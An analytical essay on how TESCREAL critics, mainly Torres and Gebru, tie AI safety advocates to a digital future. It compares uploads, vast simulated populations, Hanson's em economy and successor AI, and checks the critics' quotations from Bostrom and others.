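# How TESCREAL critics attribute the brain-emulation future to AI safety advocates

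## The TESCREAL claim and four kinds of digital future

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements and schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They treat the seven as one bundle, which they think explains why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who writes on the history and ethics of human extinction and was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement.

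The two coined the word as shorthand while drafting a paper on the ideas behind AGI. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they recalled finding that the same people were linked to several of those ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists. Listing such ties for every person made the draft unmanageable. Torres explained the acronym to a wider public in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, while the paper was still unpublished. The paper came out in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, though DAIR's *TESCREAL* page dates the term to 2023.

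The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared. The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely.

- Transhumanism, an organized movement since the late 1980s, holds that people should use technology to become posthuman, with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive.
- Extropianism was the first organized form of transhumanism, a libertarian one, with its home in the Extropy Institute (1988–2006).
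- Singularitarianism expects self-improving AI to set off change too fast for humans to follow.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), looks forward to uploaded and artificial minds spreading through space and re-engineering it.
- Rationalism is the community around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning and worries a good deal about AI.
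- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and started with global poverty.
- Longtermism makes influencing the far future a key moral priority, or in its strong form the most important one.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan disputes the grouping, calling it a loosely connected group of beliefs and asking whether the label explains anything.

### What the critics claim

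The First Monday paper mainly argues that the normative framework behind much of the drive for AGI "is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* puts it. A reader could accept either this thesis or the claim about a digital future without accepting the other.

Torres made the claim most plainly at the Truthdig event, dividing the movement into accelerationists, who think AGI will probably not kill everybody, and "doomers", who fear that it will. According to Torres, the two camps disagree about that probability but hardly at all about the future they hope for. "In both cases, they imagine this becoming digital", Torres said, and went on to mention space colonization, augmented intellects and immortality.

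In a later Truthdig essay, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that the field of AI safety emerged directly out of longtermism. According to Torres, longtermists care so much about getting AGI right because it could bring unfathomable numbers of future people into existence, most of them digital people in computer simulations.

The wording has since become blunter. Jacobin's introduction to Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025) says many Silicon Valley leaders embrace a vision in which superintelligent digital beings replace biological humans. The subheading of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025) accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about AI, of hiding a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind concern for safety.

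The critics also qualify the claim. Torres says many effective altruists have little interest in AGI, and grants that not every "TESCREAList" (a word the critics define in more than one way) holds the most radical views. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the First Monday paper, reports a similar concession about people who work on AGI. The critics therefore attribute the goal to the bundle and its leading figures, but not to every safety researcher.

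### Four futures under one word

The strength of the claim depends on what "digital" means, because the word covers several largely unrelated futures. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes a future in which people turn their own minds into software from one in which they build AIs independent of any human mind and let them replace humanity. Torres notes that the two are compatible. The Truthdig essays add a third future, that of enormous simulated populations. A fourth comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who has worked out in detail how an economy of copied minds would run.

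The first kind of digital future is a single upload, which depends on whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. Torres's example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who signed up with Nectome, a startup that preserves brains for later uploading. Torres doubts that the upload would be Altman, arguing that a self, unlike software, cannot exist in two copies. Whether or not Torres is right, one person could upload while the rest of the world stayed biological. A person can also want radical transformation without wanting to upload. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Torres also discusses, hopes for an immortal and thoroughly altered body but told an interviewer that he would rather keep a body than become a program.

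Another kind of digital future is a vast population of digital people. The standard example is Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could hold at least 10^58 of them, living in simulated worlds on planet-sized computers. Their minds might descend from human brains or be written from scratch, in which case nobody alive today would have been uploaded. This future requires space settlement and enormous computing power, but not a labor market, and it doesn't by itself require that biological humans disappear.

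The em economy is smaller and much nearer. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a world in which nearly all the work is done by copied "ems", Hanson's word for brain emulations that live and work as people. Few people need to upload for this to happen, because most wages go to copies of about a thousand original humans. The ems crowd into a few hot, dense cities on Earth, and they think so fast that space travel is painfully slow for them. Humans can't earn wages but live comfortably at the margins. Hanson expects this within a century or so and, extrapolating roughly from earlier eras, thinks it might last only a year or two of calendar time.

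The fourth kind is successor AI, an artificial mind that is not copied from any human and would take humanity's place. The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, another of Torres's examples, describes a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly prefer it to be in control instead of humanity. Such a successor could be a single system. It would not need scanned brains or a simulated population, and it might not be conscious.

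Only the em economy depends on one of the other futures, because someone has to be uploaded before there can be copies. It also overlaps with the second future, because ems are digital people who spend most of their time in virtual reality, though there are far fewer than 10^58 of them. Each of the other three can occur alone. Altman's place on Nectome's list is therefore no evidence that he wants galaxies full of simulated people, and Bostrom's estimate has no bearing on who should govern the Earth.

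### How the em economy works

Making an em takes three technologies, none of them good enough yet. Hanson listed them for the science writer Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. In Hanson's scenario, the first scans destroy the brain. A computer that combines the cell models in the arrangement the scan records should respond to inputs as the original brain did. Hanson compares this to running an old program on a new machine using an emulator, where the engineer must reproduce the old machine's behavior but needn't understand the program.

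Once an em exists, copying it is easy. The copy starts with the same memories, skills and habits as the original, then diverges. An em's speed can also be adjusted, and over a wide range, doubling it takes about twice the hardware. A "kilo-em" runs at a thousand times human speed, which is typical in Hanson's scenario.

In Gizmodo's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson points out that an em who works eight hours and rests sixteen takes up hardware for all twenty-four. A copy that works eight hours and then ends does the same work in a third of the hardware time, so Hanson expects most workers to be short-lived copies.

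The scenario centers on the effect on wages, which Hanson (1994) had already argued in *If Uploads Come First*. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to copy herself. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. If the lawyer thinks a copy on those terms would have a life worth living, she makes one, and the same reasoning applies to the next copy. Even if most uploads refuse, a few willing ones can fill the whole market, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up.

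Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 human lawyers each earn 100 a day and that running an em lawyer costs 5 a day. Suppose also that clients spend a fixed total of 100,000 a day on lawyers, so the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers doubles.

| Lawyers at work (invented) | Daily wage | Left after an em's running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 95 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 45 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 15 |
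| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0 |

The first copy earns almost 95 a day more than it costs to run, so somebody will finance it. The ten-thousandth still earns about 5 more than it costs. Copying remains profitable until there are 20,000 lawyers, when the wage has fallen to the running cost. A human lawyer who needs 40 a day to live has to leave the trade much earlier, once there are more than 2,500 competitors. By the time copying stops, far more legal work is being done than before, but no human can make a living from it.

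The cost of training barely changes the result. In the Gizmodo interview, Hanson gives the wage as the sum of three parts, which are the cost of hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If repayments on the original lawyer's training come to 10,000 a day, one em could never cover them, but 18,000 copies would each owe only about 0.56. Copying stops at that point, with the wage at about 5.56. Scarce talent also loses most of its premium, because the best lawyer can be copied as easily as any other.

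Hanson's actual prediction is looser than the toy example. He expects that by the time a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which in the example means up to about 20. He calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Human populations have escaped this for two centuries because children take decades to raise while economies grow quickly, but factories could make em hardware as fast as anyone would pay for it. Ems this poor would not suffer hunger or physical pain, because a pleasant virtual world costs little compared with running the em who lives in it. Hanson himself judges the em world fairly favorably.

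The prediction depends on several assumptions. Enough ems must agree to be copied, and they must not organize against competing with one another, according to a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. Governments must fail to restrict copying worldwide. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could prevent the outcome, but thinks it would be hard to achieve. Emulation must also arrive well before other AI can do most human jobs. In the Gizmodo interview, Hanson estimated that AI would need two to four more centuries to match humans in most areas, which now looks too long.

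### Counting, forecasting, recommending and warning

Authors may write about any of these futures for quite different purposes. Bostrom's 10^58 is an estimate of how many digital people the universe could hold, not a prediction that they will exist or a wish that they should. But such estimates also serve as premises. Torres quotes Bostrom arguing that if there is even a 1% chance of 10^52 digital lifetimes, a minuscule cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold) outweighs a billion human lives many times over. That argument supports cutting the risk. Whether it also supports creating digital people depends on whether its conclusion would still follow with a smaller, biological population.

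*The Age of Em* is mostly a forecast. In a passage on Econlib, Hanson writes that he focuses first on "expectations, rather than on hopes or fears", and asks what is likely if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. The forecast is also conditional, and he told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, but that a one percent chance is enough to justify a book. Faggella, by contrast, recommends a future. He thinks that creating a worthy successor should be the moral aim of AGI. Bostrom warns against a future in a line that Torres quotes, where he writes that it would be an existential catastrophe if machines without consciousness replaced biological intelligence.

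A single text can do several of these at once. *If Uploads Come First* forecasts that wages will collapse, warns that pirates might torture stolen copies into slave labor, and closes by advising researchers to help speed up uploading. Hanson gives this advice because he thinks a delayed transition would probably be more sudden and more unequal. A critic can therefore correctly cite the essay as advocacy of faster uploading, but would be wrong to say that Hanson set out to lower wages.

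## Which texts the critics cite for a digital future

The critics draw most often on Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. Torres argues at most length that the movement wants a digital future in the main 2023 Truthdig essay and a 2025 Tech Policy Press essay on digital eugenics. Both essays discuss mind uploading, which amounts to brain emulation, but neither mentions Hanson or an economy of ems. Hanson and the em economy also did not come up at Torres's joint event with Gebru.

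Torres (2022) also profiled Hanson, alongside other longtermists, in *Understanding 'longtermism'*, an article for Salon. The profile covers subjects unrelated to ems, but Torres defines longtermism in the article by a digital future. According to Torres, longtermists think there could be "so many digital people living in vast computer simulations" that one of our main moral duties is to bring as many of them as possible into existence.

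The table lists the people whose words or actions the critics offer as evidence of a digital future.

| Critics' text | Evidence for a digital future | Kind of future | Hanson or the em economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres, Salon, August 2022 | Bostrom; the philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill | Vast digital population; AI workers | Profiles Hanson, on other subjects |
| Torres, Truthdig, June 2023 | Goertzel; the futurist Ray Kurzweil; Bostrom; MacAskill; Altman's place on Nectome's list | Single uploads; vast digital population; AI workers | Neither |
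| Torres and Gebru, Truthdig event, 2023 | Goertzel (cited by Gebru); an estimate of 10^58 future people (cited by Torres) | Successor AI; vast digital population | Neither |
| Gebru and Torres, First Monday, April 2024, as summarized by Globaia | Goertzel; Kurzweil; Bostrom | Single uploads; sentient AI; vast digital population | Neither in the summary |
| Torres, Tech Policy Press, July 2025 | Altman; the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff; the musician Grimes; Faggella; Larry Page of Google; Yudkowsky; the philosopher Derek Shiller | Single uploads; successor AI | Neither |
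| Jacobin's introduction to Torres, November 2025 | No particular text | Superintelligent digital beings that replace humans | Neither in the introduction |

These are only some of the critics' writings. Globaia simplified the First Monday paper for a general audience, so we can't tell from its summary whether the paper names Hanson. Gebru has given a 40-minute talk on the paper, which DAIR links to. Two allied critics have written books. Alexander Thomas published one on transhumanism in 2024, and the science writer Adam Becker published *More Everything Forever* in 2025. Any of these might discuss *The Age of Em*.

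### Where the digital future comes in

Torres sometimes describes the movement as a whole without calling its future digital. At the event, Torres attributed a digital future to both camps, and one passage of the Truthdig essay mentions a posthuman utopia full of "happy" digital people. But the essay introduces the shared vision as one of abundance, immortality and a "post-human" civilization of trillions spread among the stars. Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* similarly describes posthumans colonizing the universe with the help of AGI. The specific evidence for a digital future comes from the people Torres uses to illustrate particular letters of the acronym.

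The Truthdig essay gives evidence of a digital future for four of the seven movements. Torres illustrates transhumanism with Altman and Nectome, singularitarianism with Kurzweil, cosmism with Goertzel and longtermism with Bostrom. The essay gives no such evidence for extropianism, rationalism or effective altruism. Torres illustrates rationalism with a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving some enormous number of people an eyelash in the eye, and effective altruism with the example of taking a job on Wall Street to give the money away.

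Globaia's summary of the First Monday paper has even less. Its definitions mention uploaded or digital people only under cosmism and longtermism.

This gap matters because many AI safety advocates are rationalists or effective altruists. Torres connects them to the digital future through longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism. In Torres's view, longtermists work on AI safety for the sake of future digital people. That may fairly describe a longtermist's motives, but not those of a safety researcher who simply wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades. Most of the evidence in the table doesn't apply to such a researcher. The clearest exception is the 2025 essay, where Torres quotes Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, on superintelligent successors.

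The Truthdig essay also quotes both sides of the dispute over AGI, but these quotations are not about a digital future either. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Torres's example of an accelerationist, hopes that AI will raise productivity, augment human intelligence, cure diseases and make interstellar travel possible. Yudkowsky, the example of a doomer, says that if enough people survived a nuclear war, there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday." Torres concludes that the two extremes share a fundamentalist belief that advanced technology will bring an almost unimaginable flourishing. This is weaker than Torres's claim at the event that both camps "imagine this becoming digital". The quotations support the weaker claim well enough, but someone who expected humans to stay biological could have said the same things.

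Torres relies mainly on Bostrom's estimates for the claim about vast digital populations. In the Salon article, Torres also cites Beckstead, whose 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, helped to found longtermism. The passage Torres quotes from Beckstead is about the effects of our actions over millions, billions and trillions of years. The trillions of simulated people come from Torres's own description of that future, and a reader could accept Beckstead's claim about long-term effects and still expect future people to have bodies.

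### Goertzel and Kurzweil

Goertzel is the most explicit of the cited authors about uploading. Torres, writing in Truthdig, quotes passages from *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) in which Goertzel writes that "humans will merge with technology" and that people will develop sentient AI and mind uploading. He predicts that uploading will offer an indefinite lifespan "to those who choose to leave biology behind", and that many uploaded minds will choose to live in virtual worlds. He also expects science to deliver most of what religions have promised, along with "many amazing things that no human religion ever dreamed".

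These passages are good evidence that Goertzel, a prominent AGI researcher, looks forward to a digital future. He plainly recommends it as well as forecasting it. But uploading is a choice in the manifesto, so some people could stay biological. The passages also don't cover how uploaded minds would earn a living, which is the main subject of *The Age of Em*.

The manifesto is much weaker evidence about AI safety advocates. Torres and Gebru present Goertzel as someone who wants to build AGI and who gave it its name. He is also the only person Globaia lists under cosmism, one of the seven movements. Torres relies on personal ties to link him to the safety advocates, for example by calling Bostrom and Goertzel close colleagues.

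Such ties exist, but the audiences don't overlap completely. Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, interviewed Torres for the magazine Mindplex. In the introduction, Sirius assumed that readers knew about Goertzel's AGI project, but was less sure that they knew the "eccentricities and extremities" that had become attached to rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Sirius also wanted to ask Torres whether many people really accept the whole bundle.

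Kurzweil, who works at Google, represents singularitarianism. In the Truthdig essay, Torres describes a popular version of the singularity in which "our posthuman digital descendants" colonize the universe and "wake up" its matter. Torres then quotes Kurzweil's prediction that "dumb" matter will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". The word "digital" is Torres's. It isn't unfair, because Kurzweil has long predicted mind uploading, but the quoted sentence doesn't show that.

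Kurzweil's future is also hard to place among the four kinds. The quotations in Globaia's summary describe people escaping the limits of their frail bodies, and the summary adds that humans would merge with machines. A merged human is neither a copied brain nor an AI that takes humanity's place. Kurzweil's universe of intelligent matter is closest in scale to the vast digital population, but it is unclear from the quoted sentence whether that universe would contain individual people.

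### What Gebru has said

Most of the textual research seems to be Torres's. At the Truthdig event, Gebru said she was mainly interested in the link between eugenics and AGI. She said Torres had written a lot about these people and their books, whereas she is a technologist who reads such things only when she absolutely has to.

Gebru's own evidence for a digital future comes from Goertzel. She said she learned what cosmism was while she and Torres were reading the first book on AGI, which Goertzel and a collaborator published in 2007, and that this led her to the manifesto. She concluded that Goertzel "wants to create post-humans that are not even human", which the book called "transhuman AGI". She therefore thinks Goertzel is aiming for successor AI, while Torres mostly quotes the manifesto on uploading. Both readings have some basis, since Goertzel expects both sentient AI and uploaded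 minds.

Gebru had come across the argument from large numbers more than ten years before the event, when an acquaintance told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel had given the keynote and urged people to work on AI. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity outweighs everything else, because so many people will live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous. As she retold it, the argument did not mention digital people, and it assumes only that the number of future people will be very large.

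At the same event, Gebru associated transhumanism with the first half of the acronym and said that "the real part does not have to be transhumanist". By "real" she evidently meant the last four letters, R-E-A-L, which stand for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. This distinction fits poorly with the idea of a shared posthuman goal, though she added that longtermists seem very much like transhumanists. She identified the common feature of all seven movements as an attempt to maximize some sort of utility.

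Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but said that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Between them, the two critics therefore treated both transhumanism and utilitarianism as optional for effective altruists. Most members of these movements might still hold both views, but quotations from Goertzel or Bostrom can't show how many do.

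Gebru has also treated a citation as a sign of allegiance. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes a tweet in which she wrote that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Her evidence was that Bengio was writing about "rogue AI" and prominently citing people like Bostrom. This shows that Bengio took Bostrom seriously on the dangers of AI, but not that he wants a digital future, because a person can accept Bostrom's warnings without sharing his hopes. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that Bengio had not been part of the bundle before, and that his change of view had puzzled people who knew him.

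### The change of sources in 2025

In the 2025 Tech Policy Press essay, Torres uses almost entirely different evidence than before. The phrase "digital people" appears twice in the Truthdig essay and once in the transcript of the event, but not in the 2025 essay. "Upload" and its variants appear three times in the Truthdig essay, never in the transcript and a dozen times in the 2025 essay. Bostrom, Goertzel and Kurzweil no longer appear. Altman's arrangement with Nectome is the only specific evidence of a digital future in both essays, although Torres had already described Page in 2023 as a "digital utopian" of sorts.

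The change makes sense, because Torres was making a different accusation. In 2022 and 2023, the main complaint was that longtermists neglect people alive today for the sake of astronomical numbers of future people, so Torres needed authors who had estimated those numbers. In 2025, Torres accused Silicon Valley of "pro-extinctionism", the wish for some kind of successor to replace our species. This accusation doesn't depend on the future being digital, because the successors could be uploaded minds, independent AIs or the immortal biological bodies that Thiel wants.

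The evidence about uploading in this essay is thin. Torres quotes Rushkoff, who describes other people's wish to "convert into digital form". The essay also cites a Grimes song about wanting to be software, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, an opponent who thinks that pressing the "upload" button would be a very expensive form of suicide. The remaining evidence is Altman's place on Nectome's list. But in the Truthdig essay, Torres reports that Altman also gave $180 million to Retro Biosciences, a startup that hopes to prolong life by rejuvenating the biological body.

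Torres has more evidence for successor AI, citing statements attributed to Faggella, Page, Yudkowsky and Shiller. Torres also suggests that such views are common, citing the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Lanier is in a position to know, but he is giving his own impression of people he doesn't name, and his remark doesn't show how many of them are AI safety advocates.

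### How close the articles come to ems

Torres twice discusses copying, the feature of ems that drives wages down in Hanson's scenario. The first time, in the Salon article, Torres comments on MacAskill's suggestion that AI could replace human researchers and adds that such workers could be duplicated like a Word document. This is the closest match to the em economy in any of the articles, but the workers are AIs rather than scanned humans, and MacAskill proposes them as a way to keep technology advancing if the population shrinks. There is no mention of what they would earn.

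The other discussion, in the Tech Policy Press essay, is Torres's argument that a self can't exist in two copies. If one copy of you were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once, which Torres finds incoherent.

Hanson's economy could work even if this argument is correct. An employer who wants a contract drafted needs a copy with the lawyer's skills, whether or not that copy is the same person as the original lawyer. The argument might deter some people from being scanned, particularly if the scan destroys the brain, but about a thousand originals would be enough to supply most of Hanson's workforce.

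Torres also mentions in the Salon article that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruism, gave Hanson $290,345 in 2016 to analyze scenarios for the future of AI. *The Age of Em* came out the same year. Torres cites the grant to connect Hanson to Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy program officer, and does not discuss the scenarios.

The omission is a little surprising, since the em economy fits some of the critics' themes. At the event, Gebru spoke at length about exploited workers, including the Kenyans who filtered ChatGPT's outputs, and about companies that want to replace artists with automation. Hanson describes workers who earn little more than their running costs, many of whom exist for a single shift. Neither critic used the example, so objections to Hanson's economics would not affect the case made in these articles. It would also be wrong to say that Torres presents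 the em economy in these articles as the goal of every rationalist or effective altruist.

### Allied critics

Becker's main example of a digital future is Kurzweil's, at least in the passage that has drawn comment. *The millions of instances of (accidental) torture* (Carrigan, 2025) reports Becker's objection that Kurzweil's vision of a universe subordinated to computation is colonialism on a vast scale. Because the objection is to conquering everything in reach, it would apply equally to a universe full of happy uploads and one full of unconscious machines. It would have much less force against Hanson's ems, who stay in a few cities on Earth.

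Carrigan used to think that talk of TESCREAL was slightly overstated because it took "the intellectual games of digital elites too seriously", but has begun to reconsider after reading Becker. Carrigan worries about how such a goal would play out if the most powerful people in the world really adopted it at a time of growing inequality and climate chaos. This is a reason to pay attention to the ideas of a few rich people even if most rationalists and effective altruists don't share them.

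Mollie Gleiberman, who studies effective altruism, gives Hanson a more prominent place. Gleiberman argues that the movement is really a project to steer research and policy on AI and biotechnology, despite its reputation for evidence-based charity. According to Gleiberman, the movement's founders belonged to an online subculture that formed in the mid-2000s around five transhumanist thinkers: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, David Pearce and Aubrey de Grey.

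This claim is about who influenced the founders, and it names Hanson without citing anything he wrote about ems. *The Age of Em* can't have been the influence because it appeared about ten years later, though *If Uploads Come First* had been in print since 1994. The five also don't share a single vision of a digital future. De Grey, for instance, is best known for trying to stop biological bodies from aging.

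Two other critics, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury, discuss Hanson in an article on how white futurists imagine the end of the world. They focus on his suggestion that disaster refuges might hold hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers who could restart civilization. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson complains that, based solely on that passage, they accuse him of wanting to enslave people of color. Torres quotes both the passage and their criticism of it in Salon. The Hanson text that all three critics cite is therefore about biological humans surviving a catastrophe.

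## Checking the quotations from Bostrom and MacAskill

Torres nearly always copies Bostrom's and MacAskill's words correctly, but in the text around the quotations, Torres sometimes leaves out a condition or paraphrases a possibility as a proposal. Most of the quoted passages do describe enormous numbers of digital people, but none describes an economy in which they work for wages.

### Simulated lives in "Astronomical Waste"

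Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars. He borrowed an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, which gives 10^55 for the whole supercluster. A human brain performs about 10^17, so the supercluster could run 10^38 human minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay means about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 for every second.

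Bostrom uses brain emulation in this calculation to estimate how much computing a human mind requires. He takes the brain's estimated processing power and adds that simulating its surroundings would take little more. The result is the same whether the minds come from scanned brains or are created from scratch. His population is as large as the available starlight can support, without the limit that wages set in Hanson's scenario. Bostrom assumes that the lives would be worth living, since a civilization able to colonize the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. Hanson appears only in the paper's last footnote, where Bostrom thanks him and four other people for comments.

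Bostrom then repeats the calculation for biological humans alone. If about 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and every second of delay would mean losing more than 10^13 lives. This is 10^15 times smaller than the first estimate, but Bostrom thinks what matters is "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". Torres, writing in Truthdig, correctly credits him with the idea of future people living in simulations on planet-sized computers, but doesn't mention the biological estimate. A reader of the essay could easily conclude that the argument needs a "Matrix"-like future, although Bostrom showed that it doesn't.

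Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care much more about whether humanity survives to colonize space than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years and our actions could probably delay colonization only by years or decades. He reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. But he thinks utilitarians who care mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway have a reason to hurry, because people alive today must survive long enough to enjoy the results. Anyone who hopes to upload before dying is in much the same position. People who want a digital afterlife for themselves may therefore favor faster technological progress than people who want an enormous future population.

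### The calculation with 10^52 lives

The expected-value calculation that Torres quotes in Truthdig comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, and again counts the lives of brain emulations. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10^54 years of experience for human brain emulations, or 10^52 lives of about a century each. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, and asked what it would be worth to cut existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

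1. A 1% chance of 10^52 lives is worth 10^50 expected lives.
2. A billionth is 10^-9 and a percentage point is 10^-2, so the cut in risk is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2 = 10^-20.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^50 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom concludes that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^11 × 10^9, or 10^20 lives. His premises give 10^30 lives, ten billion times more. The conclusion still follows, since anything worth 10^30 lives is worth at least 10^20, but it is a huge understatement. Torres copied the figure accurately and was, if anything, cautious in describing it as the moral equivalent of saving "billions and billions" of existing lives.

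Torres paraphrases the premise slightly inaccurately, saying that Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that 10^52 digital lifetimes will exist, but Bostrom gave the 1% chance to his estimate of how many lives the universe could support. People might survive and choose to create far fewer. The calculation therefore also needs a step from people surviving to people filling the available room, which Bostrom gets largely from his definition of existential risk. In *Astronomical Waste*, he applies the term to anything that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If our potential is 10^52 lives, a small and contented population that stayed on Earth forever would count as a catastrophe.

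In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to a defender of longtermism, Torres objects that it would also be an "existential catastrophe" if people gave up dangerous technology, lived in friendly green communities and each owned a kitten. The objection is fair to Bostrom, who counts a failure to colonize space among the outcomes to avoid. But in Truthdig Torres goes further, saying the term essentially means anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia full of "happy" digital people. Bostrom's definition mentions neither posthumans nor digital people, although a reader can see how his estimates of our potential lead to that reading.

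Other longtermists have tried to tie humanity's potential less closely to transhumanism and space settlement. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which answers an earlier short book by Torres, explains that the philosopher Toby Ord wants humanity to hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its potential before it changes itself much or settles much of space. If people then decided never to become posthuman and never to leave Earth, longtermists would not necessarily consider that potential destroyed. The same reply concedes that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom are sound, and says of a future of transhumanism and space settlement that Bostrom "certainly does think this future is ethically desirable". Torres's gloss is therefore roughly accurate for Bostrom but too narrow as a general definition.

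The calculation also treats creating a life as equivalent to saving one. Torres quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's description of Bostrom's assumption that a life's value doesn't depend on whether it "already exists or is yet to be brought into existence". Torres rejects this assumption, arguing that the loss of a best friend isn't remotely comparable to the non-birth of a merely possible person called Jack. Checking quotations can't settle this disagreement about values, and someone who agrees with Torres can disregard the 10^30 lives entirely.

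Such a person would still have a reason to prevent extinction. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive. He considered this a disaster on the same broad scale as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come first.

The 2013 paper also has a biological version, which Torres does not quote. If a billion people could live on Earth for a billion years, there could be 10^16 more lives of about a century each. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^8 lives, or 100 million. Bostrom's arithmetic is exact here. The smaller figure also makes it less strange to multiply an astronomical number by a microscopic probability, which *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* calls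 "very counterintuitive". The response favors starting with Ord's estimate that the risk this century is about one in six, and suggests that good policy might reduce it by 1–10%.

### The 10^58 lives in *Superintelligence*

The largest figure comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that someone posted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom 2014). He first counts biological humans. If one star in ten has a planet that people could inhabit, and each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, then 10^16 people would live on each planet. That comes to about 10^35 lives across all the stars we could reach. Artificial habitats in space would add several orders of magnitude.

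Bostrom turns to digital minds only after this. He estimates that computers powered by those stars could perform about 10^85 operations in total, and that running one human brain emulation for a century would take about 10^27, so at least 10^58 lives are possible. He asks the reader to imagine the emulations living happily and interacting in virtual environments. Torres summarizes this accurately in Truthdig, writing that the future could contain "at least 10^58 digital people in virtual-reality worlds". Torres then adds a comparison with the 1.3 billion people now living in poverty, which makes them seem negligible.

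This passage is better evidence for the critics than the other two, because Bostrom makes a recommendation as well as an estimate. He writes that there could be many more human-like beings if we countenance digital minds, "as we should". That could simply mean that an honest estimate must include them. But he then pictures each life's happiness as a single teardrop, enough in total to refill the oceans every second for an immense period, and concludes: "It is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy." The number is still an estimate of capacity, but the last sentence is a recommendation in his own voice, and he doesn't limit it to utilitarians. Torres could have quoted it to good effect in Truthdig.

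The passage doesn't mention wages or employers. Elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses copied workers whose pay falls to subsistence, drawing partly on Hanson. He finds much of that prospect alarming, and the 10^58 figure doesn't depend on it.

### "For standard utilitarians"

The best-known complaint about these quotations came from Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, in response to two essays by Torres. Torres had quoted Bostrom as writing that "priority number one, two, three and four should … be to reduce existential risk". In *Astronomical Waste*, that sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". Balwit argued that Bostrom was exploring the implications of one ethical view without endorsing it, and that he isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges actions purely by their results.

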